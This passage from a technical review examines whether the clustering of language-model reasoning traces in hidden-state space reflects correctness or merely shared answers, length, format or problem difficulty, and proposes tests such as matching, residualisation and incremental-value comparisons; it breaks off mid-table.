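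The prompts also need to end in the same way. In the same study, researchers ranked 24 benchmarks by how many values in Qwen2.5-7B's early hidden states were close to zero. After they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.37. A difference between datasets measured at the final token may therefore come from punctuation or wording.

Accuracy and the distance ratio both depend on the share of correct traces, so neither allows a fair comparison between a model that is right 45% of the time and one that is right 79%. Gains from choosing among traces also depend on how much room there is to improve, so one solution is to divide the gain over a random trace by the largest possible gain. On AIME 2024, choosing CLUE's nearest trace gives 68% of the possible gain for Nemotron, 55% for Polaris and 47% for DeepSeek-8B. On GPQA, the figures are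 11%, −8% and 4%, although lucky guesses inflate the possible gain on that dataset.

AUROC within each problem is the most useful measure here too, because neither the scale of the vectors nor the share of correct traces directly changes it. But it can only be computed for problems with both correct and incorrect traces, so the average covers mostly easy problems for a weak model and mostly hard ones for a strong model. The fairest comparison therefore uses only problems that both models sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

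## Do the clusters show correctness or only agreement on an answer?

In the pencil example, all six correct traces end in 27, while the two incorrect ones end in 45 and 3. When a problem has one right answer, all its correct traces give that answer, while the answers in its incorrect traces often differ from one another. If the hidden states encoded only which answer each trace gave, plus some random variation, the correct traces would still form a tight group with the incorrect ones scattered around it, even though the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

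### A hundred traces for one problem

To see how much this explains, suppose a model writes 100 traces for a problem whose correct answer is 18. Sixty traces end in 18, and the other 40 end in eight different wrong answers, five traces for each. Suppose also that all traces with answer a have the same hidden state, a unit vector μₐ, and that the vectors for different answers are orthogonal.

If pₐ is the share of traces that give answer a, the pooled centroid is c = Σ p_b μ_b, and the squared distance of a trace from it is:

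‖μₐ − c‖² = ‖μₐ‖² − 2(μₐ · c) + ‖c‖² = 1 − 2pₐ + Σ p_b²

The last term is 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.38 for every trace. The traces whose answer is 18 are therefore √(1 − 1.2 + 0.38) = 0.42 from the centroid, and the others are √(1 − 0.1 + 0.38) = 1.13 from it.

The distance depends on a trace's answer only through pₐ, so ranking traces by closeness to the centroid is the same as ranking them by how many votes their answer received. If the correct answer were 24, one of the answers with five votes, the 60 traces that answer 18 would all be wrong. The hidden states and distances would stay the same, but the tight core would consist of incorrect traces.

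| | Correct answer is 18 | Correct answer is 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 60 | 5 |
| Mean distance of correct traces | 0.42 | 1.13 |
| Mean distance of incorrect traces | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| Distance ratio | 2.67 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Random variation around each point would weaken these results without changing the pattern. For example, variation with a typical size of 0.25 would reduce the first ratio to about 2.4.

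The ratio of 4.13 that Zhang and colleagues report could arise in the same way, since it requires only that different answers lie about four times as far apart as the typical spread around each one. They call the middle of the correct group the "truth centroid", but the correct answer to that problem was also the majority answer. A problem where the majority was wrong would have shown whether the centroid represents the correct answer or the most common one.

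### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to compare how tightly traces cluster when they share a wrong answer and when they share the right one. The two groups should be equally tight if the hidden states encode only the answer, but the correct group should be tighter if correct reasoning also converges in some way beyond the answer.

Comparing pairs of correct traces with pairs of incorrect traces does not show whether the clusters reflect correctness or only agreement on an answer. In the example above, only 80 of the 780 pairs formed by the 40 incorrect traces share an answer, while all the correct pairs do. The correct pairs would therefore look more alike even if the clusters reflected only agreement. The comparison at the anchor token in *Right Makes Might* has the same problem, because Wang and colleagues did not separate the incorrect pairs that shared an answer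 from those that did not.

An example from Wang and colleagues would suit the test. On a geometry problem from the 2024 AIME, 11 of 32 traces from their baseline model gave the correct answer, 104, and eight gave 291, a plausible intermediate value. That makes 55 pairs of traces that share the correct answer and 28 that share the same wrong answer. They don't report how similar the eight wrong traces were to one another.

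The test should compare groups of different sizes by the distances between pairs of traces, because traces in a small group appear closer to their centroid. With equal true spread, five traces would appear about 10% closer than 60 would. The test should also account for the method each trace uses. A group that shares an answer could be loose because it mixes several valid methods or, if the answer is wrong, several misconceptions. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generated lines of reasoning that lead to students' wrong answers and kept 3,453 of them for 1,848 questions, an average of 1.87 per question. Its pipeline was designed to find different routes, so this average does not show how often they occur naturally.

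If correct and incorrect traces formed equally tight groups, that would be evidence against the idea that correct reasoning converges more than incorrect reasoning. Hidden states could still contain information about correctness, because the two groups could differ along one direction that separates them on every problem. Testing for such a direction requires comparing problems with different answers.

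### Hidden states that group by answer

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) provides the best evidence that answers alone can produce clusters. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. "Argentina", for instance, could answer a question about a person's citizenship, a town or a film. Rana recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, where the model starts its answer. Rana then calculated a centroid for each answer from all the questions that received it, rightly or wrongly.

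Late in the network, the nearest centroid matched the model's answer on 86% to 94% of test questions about new people, places and films. When Rana grouped the questions by their true answers instead, the nearest centroid matched the true answer only 61% to 75% of the time. The hidden states therefore reflected the answer the model was going to give more closely than the true answer.

After Rana removed the parts of each hidden state that directly raise the probability of any of the answer names, the centroids still matched the given answer 85% to 94% of the time, so the match was not just preparation to write a particular word. Pairs of models that disagreed on a question provided another check, since at least one had to be wrong. At the layer where answers first became easy to identify, a model's hidden state was closer to the centroid for its own answer than to the one for the other model's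 answer in 66% to 88% of these cases.

Rana also changed the hidden states late in the network by subtracting the given answer's centroid and adding the right answer's. This corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers, while random changes of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. The same kind of change turned 68% to 89% of right answers into a chosen wrong answer. Right and wrong answers therefore seem to be represented in much the same way.

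The hidden states contained more than the answer given. Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model chose the right option when given the same question as multiple choice. In these cases the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the hidden state, compared with fourth to eighth for other errors. This shows that the right answer was a strong candidate, but not that the model represented it as right. The model's output probabilities distinguished near misses from other errors about as well as the centroid rankings did.

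The questions were short and factual, and the models had 1 to 9 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning before the recorded token. Rana warns that multi-step reasoning may look different. The matching rates also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether wrong answers lie as close to their centroids as right ones do. The study makes the answer-only explanation much more plausible for reasoning traces, but the direct test still needs to be run on them.

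### Do errors really scatter?

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that models' errors are fairly repetitive, whereas the claim that incorrect traces scatter assumes that models go wrong in many different ways. They compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 solutions that language models wrote for the same 14 problems. They then used a separate text-embedding model to turn each passage containing an error (278 from students and 328 from models) into a vector.

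| | Student errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest neighbours | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Silhouette score | 0.334 | 0.518 |
| Number of groups that fits best | 6 | 27 |

The models' errors formed 27 small, dense groups over 14 problems, or about two recurring errors per problem if each group covered only one problem. Some of the grouping may reflect the problems' different subject matter, but the students' errors on the same problems were more diffuse.

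Mao and colleagues compared model errors with human errors, not with correct solutions, and they took their vectors from the text, not from the hidden states of the models that wrote it. Their result therefore cannot show that errors cluster as tightly as correct traces. But it is a reason not to assume that errors lack structure, especially since several tight groups would look like scatter in a plot that colours all incorrect traces red.

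Problems with few possible answers would make this easier to see. On a question with two options, all incorrect traces share an answer, so if the clusters reflect only the answer, the traces should form two tight groups. Two of Zhang and colleagues' plots show multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, and they report that the incorrect traces spread out there too. If those traces ended in the same wrong option, the spread would be evidence against the answer-only explanation. Colouring each trace by its answer would show whether they did.

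### Measuring agreement on purpose

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) explicitly uses the similarity of hidden states to measure agreement. The method adds six trainable tokens to the end of each response and averages the last-layer hidden states of those tokens. Training moves these averages closer together for responses with the same answer and farther apart for responses with different answers. The labels are the model's own answers, so two responses that reach the same wrong answer count as a match.

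Ten responses were sampled for each question, and the one most similar to the rest was chosen. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks with short answers.

| Model | Single response | Majority vote | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.6% |

The method is almost exactly as accurate as voting because it nearly always picks the same answer. On short-answer questions, it chose a response with the majority answer 97.8% of the time. Its practical advantage is that it also works on long answers, which are hard to tally as votes.

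Beating a single response is weak evidence that a score detects correctness, because Oh and Lee achieved the eight-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B with a score trained only to detect agreement. A study that claims its score detects correctness should compare it with a majority vote, but Zhang and colleagues did not include a majority-vote reward in their training experiments. They trained no extra tokens, so Oh and Lee's result doesn't prove that the distances in Zhang's study measure agreement. But Oh and Lee also found reasonable accuracy on short answers using the hidden state of the ordinary end-of-text token, which suggests that agreement is partly detectable without special training.

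*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compares distance from a centroid directly with voting, though it uses text embeddings of the final answers instead of hidden states. The method averages the embeddings of ten answers and chooses the answer nearest the average. The paper shows mathematically that when the answers form two groups, the simple average favours the larger one. If the larger group is wrong, the method "follows the majority and fails as voting does".

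Their method nevertheless scored higher than voting over five benchmarks, averaging 57.0% against 51.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 56.7% against 53.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Much of its advantage comes from recognising the same answer in different forms. On one physics question, six of the ten responses gave the correct answer, γB, but each wrote it differently, so voting by exact match produced a ten-way tie. Better matching of equivalent answers would probably bring voting closer to their method. The voting baseline also looks weak, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.8% on GSM8K with voting but 65.0% with a single answer and no random sampling.

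A hidden-state score that ignores agreement did worse. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) tested stable rank, which measures how widely the hidden states within a single response spread. Stable rank was only weakly related to correctness, and choosing the response with the highest score became less accurate as the number of responses grew. Adding responses makes the majority in a vote clearer, but it also makes an outlier more likely to have the highest score.

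### When agreement is a good guide

Answers that traces agree on are often correct, so a geometric measure of agreement is useful where answers cannot be counted. However, the measure will fail in the same cases as voting.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses problems with two possible answers. If a model is right less than half the time on one of these problems, the majority answer over many traces will probably be wrong, and adding traces makes this more likely. If each trace has a 40% chance of being correct, the majority answer is wrong 73% of the time with nine independent traces and about 90% of the time with 41.

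When many answers are possible, the correct one wins the vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can work even if only 30% of traces are correct, provided the errors are diverse. In the answer-only model, correct traces can also be closer to the centroid than incorrect ones when they are a minority. If 30 of 100 traces are correct and the other 70 split evenly among eight wrong answers, the correct traces lie 0.74 from the centroid and the incorrect ones 0.99.

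Agreement is therefore least reliable on hard problems, on questions with few options and on problems with one tempting mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions whose majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty. A sign of correctness that doesn't need an answer key would also be most useful on these problems.

### Training on a wrong majority

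The consequences are worse when a model trains on its own majority answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop in which training rewards traces with the popular wrong answer instead of correct ones. The model then gives the wrong answer more often, which makes the next majority larger. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how this deterioration develops during training.

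Rewards based on the most common answer can be accurate for most traces even when that answer is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which a wrong answer correctly gets no reward because it differs from the most common answer, which is also wrong. For example, suppose 20 of 100 traces share the most common wrong answer, 10 are correct and 70 give other wrong answers. The rewards are 70% accurate because those 70 traces correctly get none, but all 20 rewarded traces are wrong.

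The most common answer can also have a large effect on training when few traces share it. GRPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues adapt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the traces gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded trace gets a score of √((1 − f)/f). This score is 0.8 when 60% of traces share the answer and 2.0 when only 20% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This should help when the model is unsure, but it offers little protection when most traces repeat the same error.

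A reward based on distance from a pooled centroid has the same risk. Zhang and colleagues' iterative centroid gives less weight to distant traces, so if most traces in a group were wrong, it would reduce the influence of the few correct ones.

### Evidence of more than agreement

Models make some errors so consistently that agreement between samples cannot reveal them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models short factual questions and looked for wrong answers that a model gave without random sampling and repeated in all 15 random samples. In larger models, these errors were about as common or slightly more common, while inconsistent errors were much rarer. Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested whether different methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

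| Method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The probe got worse on consistent errors but remained well above chance, so the hidden states contained useful information beyond agreement. But the probe learned from labelled answers and compared answers to different questions, so it may partly have detected which questions were obscure. A pooled centroid for one question could not use this information, because all the traces would give the same wrong answer.

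Consistent errors were often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's hidden states, the AUROC on consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

The best evidence that clusters of reasoning traces reflect more than a shared answer is that CLUE, the method of Liang and colleagues, beat random choice on new AIME problems. Its centroids for correct and incorrect traces each combine problems with different answers, so a shared answer cannot explain this result. Across the six combinations of model and exam, choosing the trace nearest the correct centroid also solved four more problems out of 180 than a vote of all 64 traces, though a lead that small could be chance.

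## Could length, format or difficulty produce the separation?

Trace length might explain why CLUE, Liang and colleagues' method, works on new problems, though a shared answer cannot. Suppose the hidden state at the end of a trace reflected only the trace's length. If nearly all correct traces for a problem were about 200 tokens long, while incorrect ones were either shorter because they skipped steps or longer because they digressed, the correct traces would form a tight cluster with incorrect ones on both sides.

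Any surface feature can have this effect if it is linked both to correctness and to the hidden state.

| Feature | Possible link to correctness | Possible link to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Models write more on hard problems and after noticing a mistake, and less when they skip steps | Hidden states contain information about position in the trace |
| Truncation | A trace that hits the token limit has no answer, so it counts as wrong | Its last token may fall mid-sentence |
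| Answer format | Checking software may reject a right answer in an unexpected form | "27" and "27 pencils" end in different tokens |
| Closing phrase | A model that has run into a contradiction may end with a caveat | The final hidden state depends heavily on the words just before it |
| Difficulty | Hard problems produce more wrong traces | Attention gives the final token access to the problem itself |

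### Length, truncation and format

Length can be closely linked to correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) collected eight answers per problem from eight open models, counting Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode as separate models. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. These figures pool many problems, so part of the link comes from models writing more on hard ones.

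Measures that seem unrelated to length can also reflect it. For Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead left an AUROC of 0.611, so even here the conclusion depends somewhat on how length is corrected for.

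Like length, CLUE helps on open-ended AIME problems but barely on multiple-choice science questions. This is weak evidence that CLUE relies on length, because lucky guesses make any score less accurate on multiple-choice questions. But Liang and colleagues report no length-matched comparison, so their results don't rule out this reliance.

Truncated traces are long and count as wrong, so a small number of them could look like a distinct group of reasoning errors. The token limit also affects which traces are labelled correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found in one test that raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy by 1.14 percentage points. CLUE needs the hidden state at the marker that closes the reasoning, which a truncated trace may never reach, and Liang and colleagues do not state how they handled such traces. Excluding them can distort the sample,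 since truncation may be concentrated on certain problems. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that excluding GPT-5's truncated answers would have raised its accuracy on some sizes of addition problem by up to 58 percentage points.

Format can affect the labels too. When Althoubi's grading software could not match a response to a multiple-choice option, it marked the response wrong. These responses were also longer than average, so a failure to follow the format could show up as both an error and a difference in length.

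There is less evidence about closing phrases. Wang and colleagues found that correct traces become less alike again after the answer. Different closing phrases could explain this, but the researchers did not vary the endings to test this.

### Difficulty when problems are pooled

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a score that reflects only difficulty can appear to measure correctness. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. The score is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each question, because all ten answers have the same score, but 0.9 over all 20 answers.

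Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both traces come from the same problem, and it is usually tiny. With 30 AIME problems and the same number of traces for each, λ cannot exceed 1/30, so a pooled AUROC would depend almost entirely on comparisons between traces from different problems.

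To measure how well difficulty alone separates correct from incorrect traces, Bulut used 192,315 traces that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems. Each trace's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. The score used neither the trace's text nor the problem's, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Agents that carry out tasks over many steps show the same effect. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a score based only on task difficulty reached 0.945 when tasks were pooled and exactly 0.5 within each task.

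An earlier study had reported that the first few tokens of a trace predict whether it will succeed, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut then reconstructed this experiment by testing a probe on hidden states, using public traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 with all problems pooled, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. The within-problem score stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

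This result shows that a high pooled AUROC can fall to chance once difficulty is fixed, although it does not count against separation at the end of a trace, after the model has finished reasoning. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) therefore reports AUROC both pooled and with difficulty fixed, and treats the gap as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking problems by difficulty.

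CLUE's centroids may partly reflect problem difficulty. Liang and colleagues drew the correct and incorrect traces at random from their whole collection, so the correct traces probably came more often from easy problems and the incorrect ones from hard problems. But difficulty cannot explain all of CLUE's success. A score that measured only difficulty would be no better than chance at choosing among traces for the same problem, and CLUE did better than chance on the AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues' centroids avoid this problem because each comes from a single question.

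### Length still varies within a question

Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty but not length, which may still affect a probe's results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and uses a probe to predict whether an answer will be right before the model states it. One set of 237 pairs matched a correct and an incorrect trace for the same question. The final answer came later in the correct trace in 78% of them. The probe ranked the correct trace higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others.

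The second group had only 52 pairs, so the probe's true success rate there could be 60% or more. Still, the 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The probe may have partly detected how close the model was to finishing.

Bulut found something similar after fitting a separate probe to each of the 22 problems. Three problems showed a clear signal from the first tokens. In two of these, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

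In these cases the wrong traces were shorter, or the model committed to an answer earlier in them. Across a whole benchmark, though, wrong traces tend to be longer because hard problems take more work. A single length correction fitted to all problems could therefore adjust some comparisons in the wrong direction.

### How length changes the shape of a path

Length causes a further difficulty for studies that measure movement over a whole trace, because it enters the calculation itself. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, examined this using a measure called directness:

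directness = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

Directness is the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. It is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that wanders and ends near its start.

Longer paths are usually less direct even when nothing else changes. If each step has length 1 and a direction unrelated to the others, the distance from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Directness, which is that distance divided by the path's length, is then about 10/100 = 0.1 after 100 steps and 20/400 = 0.05 after 400. Hard problems produce longer traces, so their paths will look less direct whether or not the model reasons about them differently.

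Gjølbye and colleagues used 1,500 problems, with 500 each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (puzzles about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. They compared six pairs of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair had a model trained for reasoning and a related model trained only to follow instructions, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran every model five times on each problem and recorded its hidden states at every tenth token in five layers.

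To correct for length, they fitted a line for each model and layer:

average directness = β₀ + β₁ log(average length) + residual

The residual is how much more or less direct a problem's paths were than their length predicts. Gjølbye and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these residuals and difficulty.

Before the correction, the reasoning models' paths were much less direct on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. After the correction, the median was +0.41, and the correlation was positive in all six models. The table gives the median correlations after correction.

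| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

They describe this as a reversal in all three subjects. That is fair for the reasoning models on programming and for both groups on satisfiability, but in mathematics the correction mostly removed the link between difficulty and directness.

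The difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on programming persisted under all four corrections for length, but its size varied. Replacing log length with one over the square root of length gave results very similar to the main ones (rank correlation 0.96). A regression that also took the logarithm of directness gave results unrelated to the main ones (−0.003), and comparing problems of similar length tended to reverse their order (−0.62).

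Averaging the five attempts before fitting the line could also create some of the positive correlation. If directness is inversely proportional to the square root of length, two attempts of 2,000 and 18,000 tokens have an average directness about 49% higher than two attempts of 10,000 tokens each, although the average length is the same. Problems whose attempts vary more in length would therefore look too direct for their average length, and attempts at harder problems may well vary more.

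Gjølbye and colleagues studied difficulty, so they did not test whether correct traces cluster. They repeated their analysis separately for correct and incorrect traces. On programming problems, the reasoning models' corrected correlation was +0.40 among correct traces and +0.10 among incorrect ones. But both correlations still compare hard problems with easy ones, rather than correct with incorrect traces for the same problem.

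Its warning applies most directly to measures such as total distance travelled, which Vilas and colleagues used to predict correctness. Distance from a centroid at the final token uses only one hidden state per trace, so length can affect it only by changing that hidden state.

### A correction that removed the label

Removing surface features can also remove a real difference. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct hidden states for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and kept only the 86% of questions that the model answered correctly. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the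 kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

They then used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the response. After they subtracted these predictions, a new probe was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

This conclusion does not follow, because every deduction question came from LogiQA, every induction question from ARC and every abduction question from αNLI. Regressing on the dataset subtracts each dataset's average hidden state, which is also the average for that kind of reasoning. The three groups then have almost the same average, so a linear probe of the kind they used cannot separate them. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly and ignored format.

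The pencil traces show the same effect. The correct traces have their centroid at (4, 3) and the incorrect ones at (4, 7). Subtracting each group's centroid from its own traces moves both centroids to (0, 0), which removes the four-unit gap regardless of what caused it.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset may have removed genuine signal, and they leave for future work a milder test that removes only option count and length. Their probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, although both have four options per question, which suggests that accuracy would stay above chance in the milder test. That result would not show that the model represents deduction and induction differently, because the datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary, and the design cannot distinguish the kind of reasoning from the dataset.

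They report that option count predicts the kind of reasoning 33.3% of the time, which also looks wrong. Only αNLI questions have two options, so a probe could identify all of them and assign the rest to one of the other two kinds, making it right 66.7% of the time.

They offer two other pieces of evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. First, the model's written reasoning resembled a description of the intended kind 42.5% of the time, which they treat as close to the 33.3% expected by chance. With several hundred questions, however, 42.5% is clearly above chance. Second, they tried to change the kind of reasoning by altering hidden states, and five of 20 random changes appear to have worked at least as well as the targeted one. That test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed an effect.

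A study of correctness could make the same mistake by controlling for the final answer. A trace on the pencil problem is correct if and only if it ends in 27, so subtracting everything the answer predicts from the hidden states would erase any difference between correct and incorrect traces.

### When a mistake makes a trace longer

Most surface features correlate only partly with correctness, so correcting for one removes only part of the gap between correct and incorrect traces. Suppose a score measures correctness plus noise unrelated to length. If a researcher regresses this score on length and keeps the residuals, the gap shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size, where r is the correlation between correctness and length. That leaves 75% of the gap when r is 0.5, 19% when r is 0.9, and none when r is 1, as in Sahoo and colleagues' study.

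This kind of over-correction has a fairly simple remedy. The researcher can put both correctness and length in the regression, which estimates the effect of length by comparing traces with the same outcome. In the example, the whole gap would then survive. (Over-correction of this kind shrinks an association but does not reverse it, so it cannot explain the change of sign that Gjølbye and colleagues found.)

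Length is harder to correct for when the mistake makes the trace longer. Suppose a model adds the nine pencils instead of subtracting them, writes that 45 is more than Sara bought, and generates another 300 tokens trying to resolve the contradiction. If the final hidden state differs from that of a correct trace only because the trace is longer, correcting for length will remove the difference, even though the mistake caused it.

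Whether to correct for length depends on the question. The correction is appropriate for testing whether hidden states reveal more than a word count, but it would remove part of the effect in a test of whether mistakes change the hidden state, because mistakes do this partly by making traces longer. Length can also cause mistakes, for example when a model loses track of an early result, and data on length and correctness alone cannot show which came first.

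### Matching, residualisation and held-out formats

In matching, the researcher pairs each incorrect trace with a correct trace for the same problem that has a similar length and ends the same way, then checks whether the incorrect one is further from the centroid. This requires no assumption about how length affects hidden states. It also makes a flaw like the one in Sahoo and colleagues' study obvious, because there are no deduction questions from ARC to match with the induction questions.

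The main drawback of matching traces by length is lost data. If the incorrect traces for a problem are all much longer than the correct ones, none can be paired. The pairs that remain may be unusual, since a correct trace as long as an incorrect one may contain a mistake that the model fixed.

A shuffling test keeps more of the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, success depended on a hidden state's position in the reasoning, so the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position. Such a probe can learn how the success rate varies with position, but not which states at a given position succeed. A study of correctness could likewise shuffle labels among traces of similar length for the same problem, then check whether the real labels give a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones.

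Residualisation uses every trace and can handle several features at once. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) scores its probes after removing the effects of trace length, answer position, difficulty and other variables. But residualisation works only if the regression has roughly the right shape. If the true effect of length is curved and the researcher fits a straight line, some of the effect remains in the residuals. Fitting the regression within each problem would account for wrong traces being longer on some problems and shorter on others, though it requires many traces per problem.

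Furuya and Tanimura stretched or compressed traces to a common scale so that they could compare correct and incorrect ones at the same relative position. This does not control for length, because a point halfway through a 4,000-token trace still has ten times as much text before it as one halfway through a 400-token trace.

A researcher could also test on a held-out format, for example by calculating centroids from traces that end with a boxed number and testing them on traces that end with a plain sentence. If the separation came from the format, AUROC should fall towards 0.5. A fall would not prove that format caused the separation, because the new format could shift both groups together. Recalculating the centroids from traces in the new format would show whether that had happened.

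A success would also leave length as a possible explanation if incorrect traces were longer in both formats. Moving from open-ended to multiple-choice questions tests length more severely. When Althoubi moved from one mathematics benchmark to four others, two of them multiple-choice, the AUROC of length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. A distance score whose AUROC fell less would be harder to attribute to length.

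For closing phrases, a researcher can go further and make the endings identical by cutting each trace just after its last calculation, adding the same neutral sentence and running the model over the result. The hidden states at the final full stop would then follow the same words in every trace, including those that originally stopped mid-sentence. They could still reflect length and earlier formatting, so this test works best combined with matching on length. Liang and colleagues already have 64 traces for each AIME problem, which should be enough to try both on the problems that their models solve only some of the time.

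## What do hidden states add to the text and the model's confidence?

Matching and residualisation control only for the surface features a researcher has thought of, usually one or two at a time. A stricter test is to give a classifier many easily computed features at once and measure how much adding hidden states improves its predictions.

The researcher trains three classifiers on the same problems. One receives surface features, such as length, format and the model's confidence in its tokens. Another receives only hidden states, and the last receives both. All three then score traces for problems that none of them trained on. The result that matters is the incremental value:

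incremental value = AUROC(both) − AUROC(surface features)

The AUROC of hidden states alone doesn't show how much they add to the text and the model's confidence. Suppose surface features and hidden states each have an AUROC of 0.80. If they carry the same information, combining them leaves the AUROC at 0.80. If their errors are independent and their scores are normally distributed, combining them raises it to 0.88.

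The model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure, so a perfect reader of the same text could match any probe by working out whether the answer is right. Comparing a probe with a baseline can therefore show only that hidden states make correctness easier to detect than that particular baseline does, and a weak baseline makes them look more useful.

### Eleven text features against a probe

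Subhnil and colleagues ran this test in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, with about four attempts at each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Their baseline used eleven features of the text, such as how often sentences check earlier work, where the final answer appears and sentence length. Their probe was a small transformer that received hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at each step of the trace. The table gives AUROCs on held-out problems. The last row is the baseline plus the gains they report.

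| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.815 | 0.813 |

The probe outperforms the eleven text features by a statistically significant margin, but the margin is smaller than 0.05, the minimum difference Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count. Adding the probe to the text features raises the AUROC by about 0.04, while adding the text features to the probe raises it by less than 0.005. The probe therefore captures nearly all the predictive information in the text features, plus a little more.

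The extra information in the hidden states could be the problem's difficulty, because the eleven text features describe only the trace. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of length, rated difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model, still well above chance. They give no corrected figure for the text features. A difficulty rating also only roughly predicts which problems a particular model will fail. Comparing the four attempts at each problem with one another would have been a better control, but they do not report this.

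### Which errors the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also sorted incorrect traces by whether the model could still have recovered. At regular points along each trace, they had the model write 8 or 16 new continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. They called a trace recoverable at a point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from any later point, reached the right answer. They counted an incorrect trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

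| Incorrect traces | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
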